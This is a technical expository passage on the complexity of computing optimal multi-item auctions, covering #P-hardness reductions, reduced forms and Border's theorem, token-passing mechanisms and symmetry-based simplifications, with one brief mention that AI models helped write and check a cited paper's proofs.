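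$$\max \sum_S p(S)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} x_i - B\Bigr) u(S) \quad\text{with}\quad u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \le d_i,\;\; u(S) \ge 0,$$

where $B$ and the $x_i$ are constants that depend on the values and probabilities.

The dual of this program is a shipping problem in which each type is a place. The constants are chosen so that only the type who values every item highly has goods to ship. Every other type can receive a limited amount, and shipping one unit to type $S$ has $\text{cost}(S)$, the sum of $d_i$ over the items missing from $S$. The cheapest plan fills the places in increasing order of cost until the goods run out, at some type $S^*$. The optimal utilities are then $u(S) = \max\{\text{cost}(S^*) - \text{cost}(S),\, 0\}$.

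The optimal mechanism thus depends on a list of subsets sorted by their sums and on where in the list the goods run out. By adjusting the probability of a high value, which is the same for all items, Daskalakis and colleagues can place this point at any position $k$ among the sets of a given size. As an indicator, they also include an item whose two values differ by only 1. A chosen type gets this item for certain if her position in the list is at most $k$, and never otherwise.

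Varying $k$ gives her exact position in the list, which is the number of sets of that size with a smaller sum (plus a few ties). Computing that number is #P-hard. With 40 items and sets of 20, the list has about 138 billion entries. The last step is to check that the solution also satisfies all the constraints left out at the start and is therefore the unique optimum of the original problem. Any optimal mechanism, in any format, must then treat the chosen type the same way.

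### Identically distributed values

That construction encodes the subset-sum numbers in the differences between items. If all items look alike to the seller, this encoding is unavailable, and the problem might become easy. Liu and colleagues examined the most symmetric case, in which there are $n$ additive bidders and $m$ items, and all $nm$ values are drawn independently from one distribution $F$ with $K$ possible values. The mechanism must be DSIC and may use lotteries. The entries below combine their results with earlier ones, and each holds both for computing the optimal revenue and for constructing an optimal mechanism.

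| | $K$ fixed | $K$ part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ and $m$ fixed | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| $n$ fixed, any $m$ | polynomial time | #P-hard, already for $n = 1$ (Theorem B) |
| $m$ fixed, any $n$ | polynomial time | #P-hard, already for $m = 2$ (Theorem C); polynomial time for $m = 1$ |
| any $n$ and $m$ | explicit optimal auction for $K = 2$ (Theorem A) | #P-hard |

"$K$ part of the input" means that one algorithm must handle every $K$ in time polynomial in $K$. If any two of $n$, $m$ and $K$ are fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm exists. It exploits the symmetry among bidders or among items where the plain linear program is too big. When $K$ is fixed at three or more values and both $n$ and $m$ grow, Liu and colleagues give neither a polynomial-time algorithm nor a proof of hardness.

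**Theorem B** concerns a single buyer, for whom DSIC and BIC coincide. The proof begins with two items, each independently worth 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The bundle of both items always sells at a price of 3, for revenue of 3. At a price of 4, it sells unless both values are low, for expected revenue of $\tfrac34 \cdot 4 = 3$. Both prices are optimal among all mechanisms, and so is any random mixture of the two.

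Liu and colleagues add a few rare values near 2, with small differences that encode whole numbers. A buyer with two of these values has a total near 4, so the differences determine whether she buys at the price of 4. To encode 1, 2 and 3 with threshold 4, the rare values are about 1.984, 2.005 and 2.026. The buyer's total is at least 4 if and only if the two encoded numbers add up to at least 4. For example, 1.984 + 2.026 is above 4, and 1.984 + 2.005 is below. Six of the nine ordered pairs reach the threshold. All other types buy or refuse regardless of the encoded numbers, so revenue at the price of 4 depends on this count, while everyone still buys at the price of 3.

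A slight change to the low value makes the two prices tie at any chosen count plus one half, such as 4½. If the price of 4 is then optimal, the true count is at least 5, and if the price of 3 is optimal, it is at most 4. A few such tests with different thresholds determine the count. With $m$ items and $2m$ encoded numbers there are $(2m)^m$ combinations, about $10^{32}$ for 20 items. Two such counts give the number of solutions to a subset-sum problem.

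The harder part is to show that no other mechanism exploits the rare types and beats both prices, because we could then no longer work out the count from the optimal revenue. Liu and colleagues define a mechanism's loss as the amount by which its revenue falls short of the optimum before the rare values are added. They prove that if the loss is small, the mechanism's allocations and payments differ from those of some mixture of the two prices by at most a constant times the loss. They then make the rare values so rare that a mechanism can gain from them, relative to the mixture, at most a quarter of what it loses elsewhere.

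So the optimal mechanism in these instances is a single price for the bundle of all items, and the seller knows the two candidate prices. The problem is hard even though the optimal mechanism is simple, and it remains hard if the seller cannot use lotteries.

**Theorem C** concerns two items and many bidders. For any fixed number of bidders the linear program has polynomial size, so the difficulty must come from the number of bidders. Under DSIC, each bidder's menu depends on the others' reports, and the menus constrain one another because the bidders together can receive at most one unit of each item at any profile.

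Liu and colleagues construct distributions for which the types fall into three classes: those who buy nothing, those who buy one item and those who buy both. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the highest probabilities with which a bidder's menu offers items 1 and 2. In an optimal mechanism, a bidder who wants both items gets them with exactly these probabilities. A bidder who wants only item 1 gets it with probability $y_1 - \beta y_2$, where $\beta$ depends on her value for it. In the limiting case $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal, so her probability is a fixed fraction $1 - \beta$ of $y_1$, and the choice of possible values in $F$ determines this fraction.

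Bidders who want both items receive equal amounts of each, so they are limited by whichever item the single-item bidders take more of. A simplified version with the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 6 and target 8 shows how this leads to a count. One bidder wants only item 1 and takes $R$ hundredths of it. Two others want only item 2 and take, in hundredths, two different numbers from the list, with all six pairs equally likely. A fourth bidder wants both items and gets $1 - \max(R, s)/100$ of each, where $s$ is the sum of the pair.

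The six possible sums are 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 11. When $R$ is between 7 and 8, item 1 is the scarcer item for two of the six pairs, so raising $R$ by 1 lowers the fourth bidder's average share by 2/6 of a hundredth. When $R$ is between 8 and 9, item 1 is scarcer for four of the six pairs, and the same increase lowers her average share by 4/6 of a hundredth. The slope therefore changes by 2/6 of a hundredth at $R = 8$, where the numerator 2 is the number of pairs that add up to 8.

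The optimal revenue in the full construction depends on these shares and on contributions from many other profiles. Near the target, these other contributions are polynomials in $R$ of degree less than $n$, the number of bidders. Liu and colleagues compute the optimal revenue at $n + 1$ nearby values of $R$ and combine the results so that the polynomials cancel, which leaves the jump in the slope. They also give a very high value a tiny probability in $F$, which removes the seller's incentive to use menus of any other form.

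Constructing an optimal mechanism is also hard. This needs a separate proof, because the difficulty of computing the revenue could come only from adding up payments over exponentially many profiles. Liu and colleagues exhibit a single report profile at which, in every optimal mechanism, two bidders' probabilities of receiving each of the two items reveal the answer to the underlying hard problem.

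With two items, a seller can compute the best BIC revenue in polynomial time, because a BIC constraint depends only on each type's average outcome. Computing the best DSIC revenue is #P-hard, so DSIC is harder to optimise than BIC unless every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm. For a puzzle with 50 numbers, the reduction creates an auction with 102 bidders and 406 possible values. Each bidder has about 165,000 types, which a polynomial-time BIC algorithm can handle in principle, but the DSIC constraints apply separately at about $10^{532}$ profiles.

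According to the paper's statement on AI methodology, the authors conceived Theorems A and B and the key steps of their proofs; GPT-6 Pro wrote out the details and did much of the technical work on Theorem C; Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra helped draft the text and check the proofs; and the authors verified everything.

### Correlated values and a full list of profiles

All of these #P-hardness results rely on a short input. If bidders' values can be correlated arbitrarily, the input must list every type profile with its probability, and the linear program's size is polynomial in the length of that list. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg, 2010) uses such a program to find the best single-item DSIC auction with lotteries.

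DSIC has to hold for every report, including reports that lead to profiles of probability zero, so their program must specify outcomes for those profiles too. It is enough to add the profiles that one bidder can reach by changing her report, for a total of at most $n$ times the square of the original number. The method extends to several items with additive or unit-demand bidders, but Dobzinski and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard for a richer class of preferences, known as OXS, even when the full list is given and lotteries are allowed.

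Without lotteries, the difficulty of finding an optimal auction depends on the number of bidders. For one item and bidders with correlated values, Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two bidders and proved that the problem is NP-complete for three or more. They recast it as an independent-set problem, which means choosing points in a network to maximise total profit when no two chosen points may be joined by a line. With two bidders, the points split into two groups with lines only between the groups, and the problem can be solved efficiently on such networks. With three bidders, the network loses this structure.

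Dobzinski and colleagues gave another explanation for the two-bidder case, showing that any truthful lottery auction of one item is equivalent to a random choice among truthful deterministic auctions. At least one of those auctions earns as much as the average, so lotteries cannot raise the maximum revenue, and the linear program also leads to the best deterministic auction. For three bidders with three values each, they found a lottery auction that is not equivalent to any such random choice.

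### Small, typical and near-optimal cases

A hardness proof describes how computation must grow as instances get larger, but sets no minimum for any particular auction. The solver run for two bidders and three items, for example, finished after 69 hours. Theorems B and C do not show that the problem is intractable for a seller with two items and three bidders, whose linear program grows only polynomially in $K$.

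The proofs also do not show that typical instances are hard, because the hard ones require extraordinary precision. In the construction for Theorem B with ten items, some of the rare values differ from each other by less than a trillionth of the gap between the two main values, which is finer than any seller's knowledge of her customers. The reductions need such numbers because subset-sum is easy when the numbers are small, since a table of reachable totals then counts the solutions quickly. Showing that optimal auctions are hard for randomly chosen or realistic distributions would require a different kind of proof.

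Most of these results also do not rule out computing near-optimal mechanisms efficiently. In Theorem B, with two items and a total probability of 0.001 for the rare values, a seller who picks the wrong one of the two prices loses at most about a millionth of the revenue. Theorem C shows that even approximating the DSIC revenue is #P-hard, but the permitted error is part of the input and may be exponentially small, so the theorem does not rule out a fast algorithm that gets within 1%. In their paper on pricing, Daskalakis and colleagues note that all of their hard instances have approximation schemes, which are algorithms that get as close to the optimum as one likes in polynomial time.

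Papadimitriou and Pierrakos proved that even getting arbitrarily close to the best revenue is NP-hard when one item is sold without lotteries to three or more bidders with correlated values. Even when approximation is feasible, it may be of little help to economists who want to know what an optimal mechanism looks like, because a mechanism that earns almost as much can have a completely different structure.

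## Replacing full type profiles with each agent's average outcome

With two bidders, three items and five values per item, most of the linear program's 125,000 unknowns describe distinctions that do not matter to the bidders under BIC. A bidder reports before she learns anyone else's type, so she cares only about what each report brings her on average. Her *reduced form* lists her probability of getting each item and her expected payment for every type she could report.

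Write $\pi_{ij}(v_i)$ for the average of $x_{ij}(v_i, v_{-i})$ over the other bidders' types, and $q_i(v_i)$ for the average of $p_i(v_i, v_{-i})$. For additive bidders the BIC constraint becomes

$$\sum_j v_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}(v_i) - q_i(v_i) \;\ge\; \sum_j v_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}(v_i') - q_i(v_i'),$$

and the expected revenue is $\sum_i \sum_{v_i} f_i(v_i)\, q_i(v_i)$, where $f_i(v_i)$ is the probability that bidder $i$ has type $v_i$. This works only if the bidders' types are independent of each other, so that a given report brings the same averages whatever the bidder's true type is. One bidder's values for different items may still be correlated.

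Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, write the seller's whole problem in these terms. The program has $nmK^m$ probabilities and $nK^m$ payments, or $750 + 250 = 1{,}000$ unknowns in the example. It still has 31,000 BIC constraints, but each involves 8 unknowns, compared with 1,000 per constraint in the full-profile program. A third bidder adds only 500 unknowns and 15,500 BIC constraints.

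This program guarantees only that agents don't lose on average by taking part, but the seller can satisfy the stricter version of IR without losing revenue. Suppose the items a certain type wins are worth 8 to her on average, and her expected payment is 6. The seller can charge her 75% of her reported value for the items she receives. Her expected payment is still 6, and she never pays more than her items are worth to her.

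### Border's condition

The smaller program lacks the supply constraints, which limited each item to one bidder at every profile. The payments can still be implemented, since the seller can charge bidder $i$ the amount $q_i(v_i)$ whatever the others report. But some combinations of winning probabilities are impossible, because the bidders compete for the same item.

Alaei, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction*, illustrate this with one item and two bidders, each of whom has a high or a low type with probability 1/2. Consider two reduced forms for a bidder:

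- (a) she wins for certain if her type is high, and never if it is low;
- (b) she wins with probability 1/2 whatever her type.

Both bidders can have (b), because the seller can toss a coin. Bidder 1 can have (a) while bidder 2 has (b) if bidder 1 gets the item when her type is high and bidder 2 gets it otherwise. But they cannot both have (a), because both types are high a quarter of the time and only one bidder can get the item.

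Border's theorem turns this observation into a complete test. Choose any set $S_i$ of types for each bidder. The probability that the item goes to somebody whose type is in her set cannot exceed the probability that such a bidder is present:

$$\sum_i \sum_{v_i \in S_i} f_i(v_i)\,\pi_i(v_i) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \Pr[v_i \in S_i]\bigr).$$

Every auction passes this test. Steven Matthews conjectured the converse, that every reduced form that passes the test for every choice of sets comes from some auction. Kim Border proved this in 1991 for bidders with identical distributions, and he and others later extended the result to bidders with different distributions.

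In the example, let each set contain only the high type. If both bidders have (a), the left side is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$ and the right side is $\tfrac34$, so no auction can deliver this combination. If both have (b), each of the four bidder-type pairs contributes $\tfrac14$ to the left side. The two high types together give $\tfrac12 \le \tfrac34$, and all four pairs give $1 \le 1$. The inequality also holds for the other sets.

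The drawback is that each set of types adds an inequality, and bidders with $D$ types in total have $2^D$ such sets. With two bidders and 125 types each, that is $2^{250}$, or about $10^{75}$ inequalities per item. The original program needed only 15,625 supply constraints per item.

### Finding a violated inequality quickly

The *ellipsoid method*, a general algorithm for linear programs, can handle a very long list of inequalities if there is a fast way to find a violated one. In each round, it proposes a value for every unknown. A subroutine called a *separation oracle* either confirms that these values satisfy all the constraints or returns a constraint they violate, which the algorithm uses to narrow the search. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of unknowns and the length of the numbers involved, however many inequalities there are.

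For a given proposal, most of Border's inequalities are redundant. It is enough to test sets that contain, for each bidder, every type whose probability of winning is above some cutoff. The cutoff can differ between bidders, which leaves about 15,625 sets in the example, and the number grows exponentially with the number of bidders. Cai and colleagues proved that one set for each type of each bidder is enough, for a total of 250.

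To get down to 250, they needed a way to compare types across bidders. Using the same cutoff for everyone does not work. In one of their examples, bidder 1 is strong with probability 1/8, wins with probability 5/8 when strong, and never wins when weak. Bidder 2 is strong with probability 1/2, always wins when strong, and wins with probability 3/4 when weak. No auction can do this, because bidder 2 takes the item whenever she is strong, which leaves bidder 1 at most a 1/2 chance of winning. Border's inequality fails for the set of the two strong types, where the left side is 37/64 and the right side is 36/64. But a common cutoff low enough to include bidder 1's strong type, at 5/8, also includes bidder 2's weak type, at 3/4, so it never tests the two strong types alone.

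The remedy is to multiply each type's winning probability by the probability that the same bidder has a type no stronger than that one. The strong types of bidders 1 and 2 then score 5/8 and 1, and bidder 2's weak type scores $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac38$. A common cutoff of 1/2 now selects exactly the two strong types. The oracle sorts all types by this score and, for each position in the list, tests the set of types from the top down to that position, which takes little more time than the sorting. The program cannot include just these 250 inequalities from the start, because the proposal determines which ones matter.

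### From averages back to an auction

The solution of the program is a table of averages, so the seller still needs a rule for allocating the item at each profile. Cai and colleagues build this rule from rankings, each of which orders all bidder-type pairs and the option of keeping the item. The item goes to the highest-ranked pair present, or stays with the seller if keeping it ranks higher. Every feasible reduced form is a weighted average of the reduced forms of at most $D + 1$ rankings, or 251 in the example. The seller draws one of these rankings at random, with the weights as probabilities, and applies it to the reports.

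An auction rebuilt from the averages can be very different from the one that produced them. Suppose two bidders each have type A or type B with equal probability, and bidder 1 wins when the types match while bidder 2 wins when they differ. No ranking of the types produces this allocation, because 1A (bidder 1 with type A) would have to rank above 2A, 2A above 1B, 1B above 2B, and 2B above 1A. But every type wins with probability 1/2, so a coin toss between the two bidders has the same reduced form. Under BIC, nobody has a reason to prefer either auction.

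With several items and additive bidders, the oracle can test each item separately. If one auction produces the right averages for item 1 and another does for item 2, the seller can run both side by side. A bidder's chance of winning item 1 may still depend on her values for the other items, since each auction takes her whole type as input, but it need not depend on who wins those items.

For additive bidders with independent types, Cai and colleagues compute an exactly revenue-optimal BIC mechanism in time polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types per bidder. They make no assumption about the shape of the type distributions.

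Additivity is essential, because for other bidders the probability of getting each item does not determine the expected value of the outcome. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two items and values either at 1. One auction gives her one item chosen at random, and another gives her both items with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. She gets each item with probability 1/2 in both auctions, but her expected value is 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

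### Welfare maximisation as the test

Many allocation problems have constraints that tie the items together, such as a rule that each family may buy at most one house or that a patient may not book two overlapping appointments. Item-by-item tests fail under these constraints. *Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2012) gives a method that works for any such constraints, provided the seller has an algorithm for the welfare problem of choosing the permitted allocation with the highest total value.

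A feasibility test gives each combination of bidder, type and item a score, which may be negative. An auction's average total score depends only on its reduced form. The highest possible average comes from choosing, at every profile, the permitted allocation with the highest total score. Finding that allocation is the welfare problem with scores in place of values, so the seller can use her existing algorithm. If a reduced form would score above this maximum, no auction can deliver it. Cai and colleagues proved the converse too, so a reduced form is feasible exactly when it does not exceed the maximum for any set of scores.

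Border's condition for one item is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. In the example with two high types, selling to a high type scores 1 and selling to a low type scores 0. If both bidders had (a), the average score would have to be 1, but even an auction that always sells to a high type when there is one averages only 3/4.

The separation oracle solves another linear program to find the scores that make the shortfall as large as possible. This inner program has one constraint for every feasible reduced form, but the oracle needs to check only one for any given scores. It runs the welfare algorithm to find the auction that does best on those scores and checks the constraint for that auction. If that constraint holds, so do all the others.

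To find an auction's average score exactly, the algorithm must go through every type profile, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of bidders. Cai and colleagues instead draw a random sample of profiles and solve the problem exactly for that sample. A plain sample would miss rare types, so they also draw extra profiles for each type of each bidder, with that type held fixed. With high probability, a sample of polynomial size has a set of feasible reduced forms close to that of the true distribution.

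The final auction works in four steps:

1. Draw one of a list of score tables at random.
2. Replace each bidder's report with the scores for the reported type.
3. Run the welfare algorithm on the scores.
4. Charge the payments that the linear program found.

With two bidders, three items and 125 types per bidder, the list needs at most 751 tables. The scores play the role of Myerson's virtual values. His auction needs only one set of virtual values, and a formula gives them. Here, an algorithm computes both the scores and the probabilities of the tables, and the payments follow no particular pattern.

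For values between 0 and 1, the auction earns within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue with probability at least $1 - \eta$ over the algorithm's random choices. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types per bidder, as well as in $1/\varepsilon$, $\log(1/\eta)$, the length of the input numbers and the running time of the welfare algorithm. The auction is only approximately truthful. By lying, a bidder can gain on average up to $\varepsilon$ times the number of items the lie would win her, or up to $\varepsilon$ if that number is below 1.

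For the houses, the welfare problem is to match families to houses so that the total score is as high as possible, and fast algorithms for this have existed for decades. If the welfare problem is hard, the theorem gives no fast method.

### Passing a token

Alaei and colleagues avoid the exponential list of inequalities in another way, by describing the auction itself more cleverly. Their mechanism for one item is a game with a token:

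1. A dummy agent, who stands for the seller, starts with the token.
2. The real agents take turns in a fixed order. Each one takes the token from its current holder with a probability that depends on her own type and the holder's type.
3. Whoever has the token at the end gets the item. If the dummy still has it, the seller keeps the item.

The designer chooses only the table of probabilities for step 2. For example, if bidder 1 takes the token from the dummy only when her type is high, and bidder 2 always takes it from the dummy but never from bidder 1, then bidder 1 has reduced form (a) and bidder 2 has (b). The bidders cannot both have (a) in this game either, because if bidder 1 is certain to win with a high type, bidder 2 must never take the token from her and so wins with a high type only half the time.

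Alaei and colleagues prove that the game can produce every feasible reduced form. They suppose that the game cannot produce some reduced form, and take the table that comes closest to it. They then find a group of types for which the token always ends up with an agent whose type is in the group, if there is one. Yet the reduced form requires the group to win more often than such an agent is present. It therefore violates Border's inequality for that group, so no auction can produce it.

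A small system of linear inequalities describes the game. One set of variables gives the probability that a particular agent has a particular type and holds the token after a particular turn. Another gives the probability that an agent of one type takes the token from an agent of another. Linear equations connect the two sets, because the token is always in exactly one place. The number of variables and constraints grows with the square of the total number of types, and the seller can read the table for step 2 from the solution.

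With two bidders and 125 types each, this adds about 16,000 unknowns per item, roughly the number of type profiles, so the method saves little. It saves far more as the number of bidders grows. With ten, it adds about 700,000 unknowns per item, compared with $9 \times 10^{20}$ profiles.

Alaei and colleagues argue that one linear program of this kind is practical to solve, unlike methods that rely on the ellipsoid algorithm, which is efficient in theory but slow in use. However, Kolesnikov, Sandomirskiy and colleagues (2022), who computed auctions with a different form of Border's condition in *Beckmann's approach to multi-item multi-bidder auctions*, knew of no earlier implementation of any algorithm based on this reduction.

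The token game also splits the design problem by agent. For each agent, the seller computes the most revenue obtainable from her alone, given a cap on how often each of her types may be served. The seller then chooses the caps to maximise the sum of these revenues, subject to the inequalities of the game. The single-agent problem can be quite complicated, since an agent may have a private budget, dislike risk, or care which version of the service she gets, like a diner who gets a table and then chooses from the menu. The other agents are affected only by whether she is served.

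If the seller can serve up to $k$ agents, the right side of Border's condition becomes the average of the smaller of $k$ and the number of agents whose types are in their sets. With two units, both bidders in the example can have (a), because the right side for the two high types rises from 3/4 to 1. Alaei and colleagues handle this case by drawing a random priority list of types and serving the first $k$ agents whose types appear on it.

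### Other goals and other valuations

*Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) extended the approach to bidders with any kind of valuation. It replaced the probabilities of getting each item with the average value a bidder would get from the outcome of a report. A bidder needs only these averages to compare reports, whether or not her valuation is additive.

They also allowed any concave objective, meaning one for which a random mixture of two outcomes is at least as good as the average of the two. The seller needs an algorithm that maximises the objective plus a virtual-welfare term, and if that algorithm gets within some factor of the optimum, so does the mechanism. Earlier work had shown that no general reduction can use the original objective alone, so the extra term is needed.

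One application is a fairness goal, maximising the average value of the bidder who gets least. If two bidders both value an item at 1, a coin toss gives each an average of 1/2. For additive bidders, solving the design problem requires only an algorithm that finds the permitted allocation with the highest total weight, so the optimal mechanism can be computed in polynomial time for problems like house allocation.

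For revenue, the algorithm has to maximise virtual welfare alone. With a single bidder, this means maximising differences between valuations, which can be much harder than maximising welfare. Suppose the bidder's valuation is *monotone submodular*, meaning that more items never make her worse off and an item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a smaller one inside it. The seller can maximise her welfare by giving her everything, but the difference between two such valuations can rise and fall in complicated ways as the bundle changes. Cai and colleagues proved that with one such bidder no polynomial-time algorithm gets within any polynomial factor of the optimal revenue, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

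That result holds even when the bidder has few possible types, so the difficulty doesn't come from the number of types. It is also much stronger than the earlier hardness result for OXS preferences, which uses instances with only two types. With two types, the seller can ignore one and charge the other her full value for her favourite bundle, and the better of these two choices earns at least half the optimal revenue.

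### What the averages leave out

The reduced form removes the number of bidders from the exponent but not the number of items. An additive bidder still has $K^m$ types, so Liu and colleagues describe the BIC problem as polynomial only when the number of items is fixed. With ten bidders, three items and five values per item, the program has 5,000 unknowns and 155,000 BIC constraints. With two bidders and ten items, it has 215 million unknowns and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ BIC constraints. A single buyer has no rivals to average over, so the reduced form is the full mechanism and the method saves nothing.

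The reduction fails under DSIC because DSIC compares a bidder's reports separately for each combination of the others' reports. Suppose type A values the item more than type B, and consider the auction in which bidder 1 wins when the two types match. On average every report wins with probability 1/2, so nobody gains by lying if the item is free. But if a type-A bidder 1 learned that her rival had reported B, she would win by reporting B and lose by reporting A. The auction therefore violates DSIC, while the coin toss satisfies it despite having the same reduced form.

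With several items, requiring DSIC can cost the seller revenue, and it makes the optimum #P-hard to compute even for two items.

When types are correlated, a single average payment for each report cannot describe the incentives, because the average also depends on the bidder's true type. In Myerson's example of two bidders whose values tend to agree, reporting 10 comes with a side bet that costs a bidder nothing on average if her value is 10, but 15 if it is 100, because she then thinks her rival is more likely to have a high value.

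Cai and colleagues deal with this by recording the average allocation that each possible true type would expect from each report. This *second-order* reduced form has $K^{2m}$ entries for each bidder and item instead of $K^m$, or 15,625 instead of 125 in the running example. Every feasible second-order form can again be produced by a random mixture of score-maximising rules, although a bidder's scores now also depend on how likely the others' reports are given each of her possible types. But if types can be correlated arbitrarily, the input must still list every type profile, so the size of the problem remains exponential in the number of bidders.

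### Problems with no usable version of Border's condition

Border's condition has exact and computationally useful counterparts for a few other problems, such as selling several identical units to bidders who each want one. *Public Projects, Boolean Functions, and the Borders of Border's Theorem* (Gopalan, Nisan and Roughgarden, 2015) gives strong evidence that few other problems have such counterparts.

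Their main example is a decision on whether to build a bridge. Each of $n$ people values the bridge at either 0 or a known amount $a_i$, with equal probability, and if the city builds it, everybody can use it. A reduced form gives the probability of building conditional on each person's type. Even with two people, it is not obvious which reduced forms are possible. Suppose the city builds the bridge half the time overall. It can build with probability 0.7 when person 1 wants the bridge and 0.7 when person 2 does, but it cannot raise both probabilities to 0.8. The highest value both can reach is 0.75, which the city achieves by building whenever both people want the bridge and half the time when exactly one does.

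The optimal mechanism for this problem is easy to find. A person who wants the bridge has virtual value $a_i$, one who does not has virtual value $-a_i$, and the city should build if the total is positive. With amounts of 2, 3 and 5, the total is 10, 6 or 4 in three of the eight equally likely profiles and never positive in the others, so the expected revenue is $20/8 = 2.5$. With 40 people there are about a trillion profiles to average over, and Gopalan and colleagues proved that computing this average exactly is #P-hard.

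If the possible reduced forms could be described by linear inequalities, like Border's, that a computer could easily recognise and check, then an algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems could compute the optimal revenue in polynomial time. Since the revenue is #P-hard to compute, the same kind of algorithm could then solve every counting problem in #P, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

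The same barrier applies to auctions in which each bidder wants a particular pair of items. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) present this as a matching problem in which the items are points, each bidder is a line between two of them, and the winners' lines may not touch. The barrier also applies to selling several different items to bidders who each want only one. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the approximation in the 2012 algorithm is unavoidable for most of the problems it covers. The barrier does not rule out good mechanisms. The city can run the best mechanism for the bridge by adding up 40 numbers, and the 2012 algorithm gets within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimal revenue for houses.

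## Symmetry and other structure that shrinks the problem

The reduced form does not help when there are many items, because an additive bidder still has $K^m$ types. Many of these types differ only in which item has which value. If the items are interchangeable to the seller, she can merge such types without losing revenue.

### Averaging over relabelled mechanisms

*On Optimal Multi-Dimensional Mechanism Design* (Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2011) illustrates this with a buyer who wants only one of two items, each worth 4 or 5 to her independently and with equal probability. The best menu without lotteries prices one item at 4 and the other at 5, and earns 4.25 on average. Because the items are interchangeable, the seller could instead ask for the buyer's values and then toss a coin to decide which item gets the lower price. A buyer who values both items at 4 then gets a random item for 4. A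 buyer who values item 1 at 5 and item 2 at 4 always gets item 1, and pays 4 or 5 depending on the coin. Averaging over the coin gives a symmetric menu, which offers either item for 4.5 or a random item for 4 and also earns 4.25.

Suppose that renaming the items leaves the probability of every type profile unchanged. The seller can then take an optimal mechanism and make one copy of it for each way of renaming the items. Every copy is truthful and earns the same revenue. If the seller collects the reports and then picks a copy at random, truth-telling is still best, because it is best in every copy. The combined mechanism treats all items alike. If bidders have the same distribution, the seller can average over their names too. Daskalakis and Weinberg prove this for DSIC and BIC, and for correlated or continuous values. The argument depends on allowing lotteries, because picking a copy at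 random produces them.

The seller has to rename bidders and items separately. For example, if a mechanism gives both items to bidder 1, swapping the pair (bidder 1, item 2) with (bidder 2, item 1) would give item 1 to both bidders.

In a symmetric mechanism, the outcome at one profile determines the outcome at every renamed version of it, so the linear program needs unknowns for only one profile in each such group. With a single buyer, all that matters is how many items she values at each level. The number of these *multisets* of values is

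$$\binom{m+K-1}{K-1}.$$

| Items | Values per item | Types ($K^m$) | Multisets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 35 |
| 10 | 5 | 9.8 million | 1,001 |
| 20 | 5 | 95 trillion | 10,626 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 million | 21 |
| 3 | 100 | 1 million | 171,700 |

For a fixed number of values $K$, the count grows only as $m^{K-1}$, where $m$ is the number of items. But symmetry helps little when $K$ is large, as the last row shows. A group contains at most $m!$ types, so with three items symmetry reduces the count by at most a factor of 6.

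### What has to stay fixed

With several bidders, renaming the items changes every bidder's report at once. If two bidders each have two possible values for an item, the item has four possible pairs of values, so a profile for 20 items is a multiset of 20 draws from four possibilities if item names are ignored. There are 1,771 of these multisets, compared with about a trillion profiles when the items are told apart. A third bidder raises the number to 888,030, and it grows exponentially with the number of bidders. The same argument applies with the roles of bidders and items reversed if the bidders are interchangeable and the number of items is fixed.

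Daskalakis and Weinberg turn this into exact polynomial-time algorithms for two cases, both with a fixed number of possible values per item:

- The number of bidders is fixed, and each bidder's distribution treats all items alike. Different bidders may have different distributions.
- The number of items is fixed, and all bidders have the same distribution, which may correlate one bidder's values in any way.

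In the first case a bidder can still misreport in $K^m$ ways. Daskalakis and Weinberg deal with this by proving that in a symmetric BIC mechanism a bidder is at least as likely to win an item she values more as one she values less. To see why, suppose she values item 1 at $v_1$ and item 2 at a smaller $v_2$, and wins them with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. If she swaps the two values in her report, symmetry swaps the probabilities and leaves her payment unchanged. She can't gain from this in a BIC mechanism, so $(v_1 - v_2)(\pi_1 - \pi_2) \ge 0$. Therefore a lie that ranks the items differently from her true values is never better than reporting the same values in the true order. With 20 items and two values, the program then has to rule out only 20 lies for each of the 21 merged types.

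Under BIC, symmetry also shortens the reduced form. Cai and colleagues note that an item-symmetric reduced form needs only one list of winning probabilities for each multiset of values. With 20 bidders, 20 items and two possible values per item, that is at most 8,400 probabilities.

DSIC has no such shortcut, and merging symmetric profiles doesn't shrink the problem enough on its own when there are many bidders and many items. With 20 of each, and two possible values for each bidder-item pair, there are $2^{400}$ profiles. Each group contains at most $(20!)^2$ of them, so more than $10^{83}$ groups remain.

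Real items are rarely identical, but weaker assumptions are often enough to merge types. Daskalakis and Weinberg describe a seller with equal numbers of baseball caps from four teams, where each bidder is a fan of one unknown team. A bidder's values for the caps are strongly correlated, but if the teams are about equally popular, the distribution is still symmetric across caps. A seller who also has jerseys can merge types within each kind of item. With ten items of each kind and two possible values per item, there are $11 \times 11 = 121$ merged types.

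Small errors in the values reduce revenue by a bounded amount. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and a bidder's true value for an item is at least the symmetric model's value and exceeds it by at most $\delta$. Daskalakis and Weinberg show how to turn a BIC mechanism for the model into one for the true distribution. With $\delta = 0.0001$, at most two items to sell and a model revenue of 1, their bound on the lost revenue is about 0.04. They guarantee a fast conversion only if the true distribution is also symmetric.

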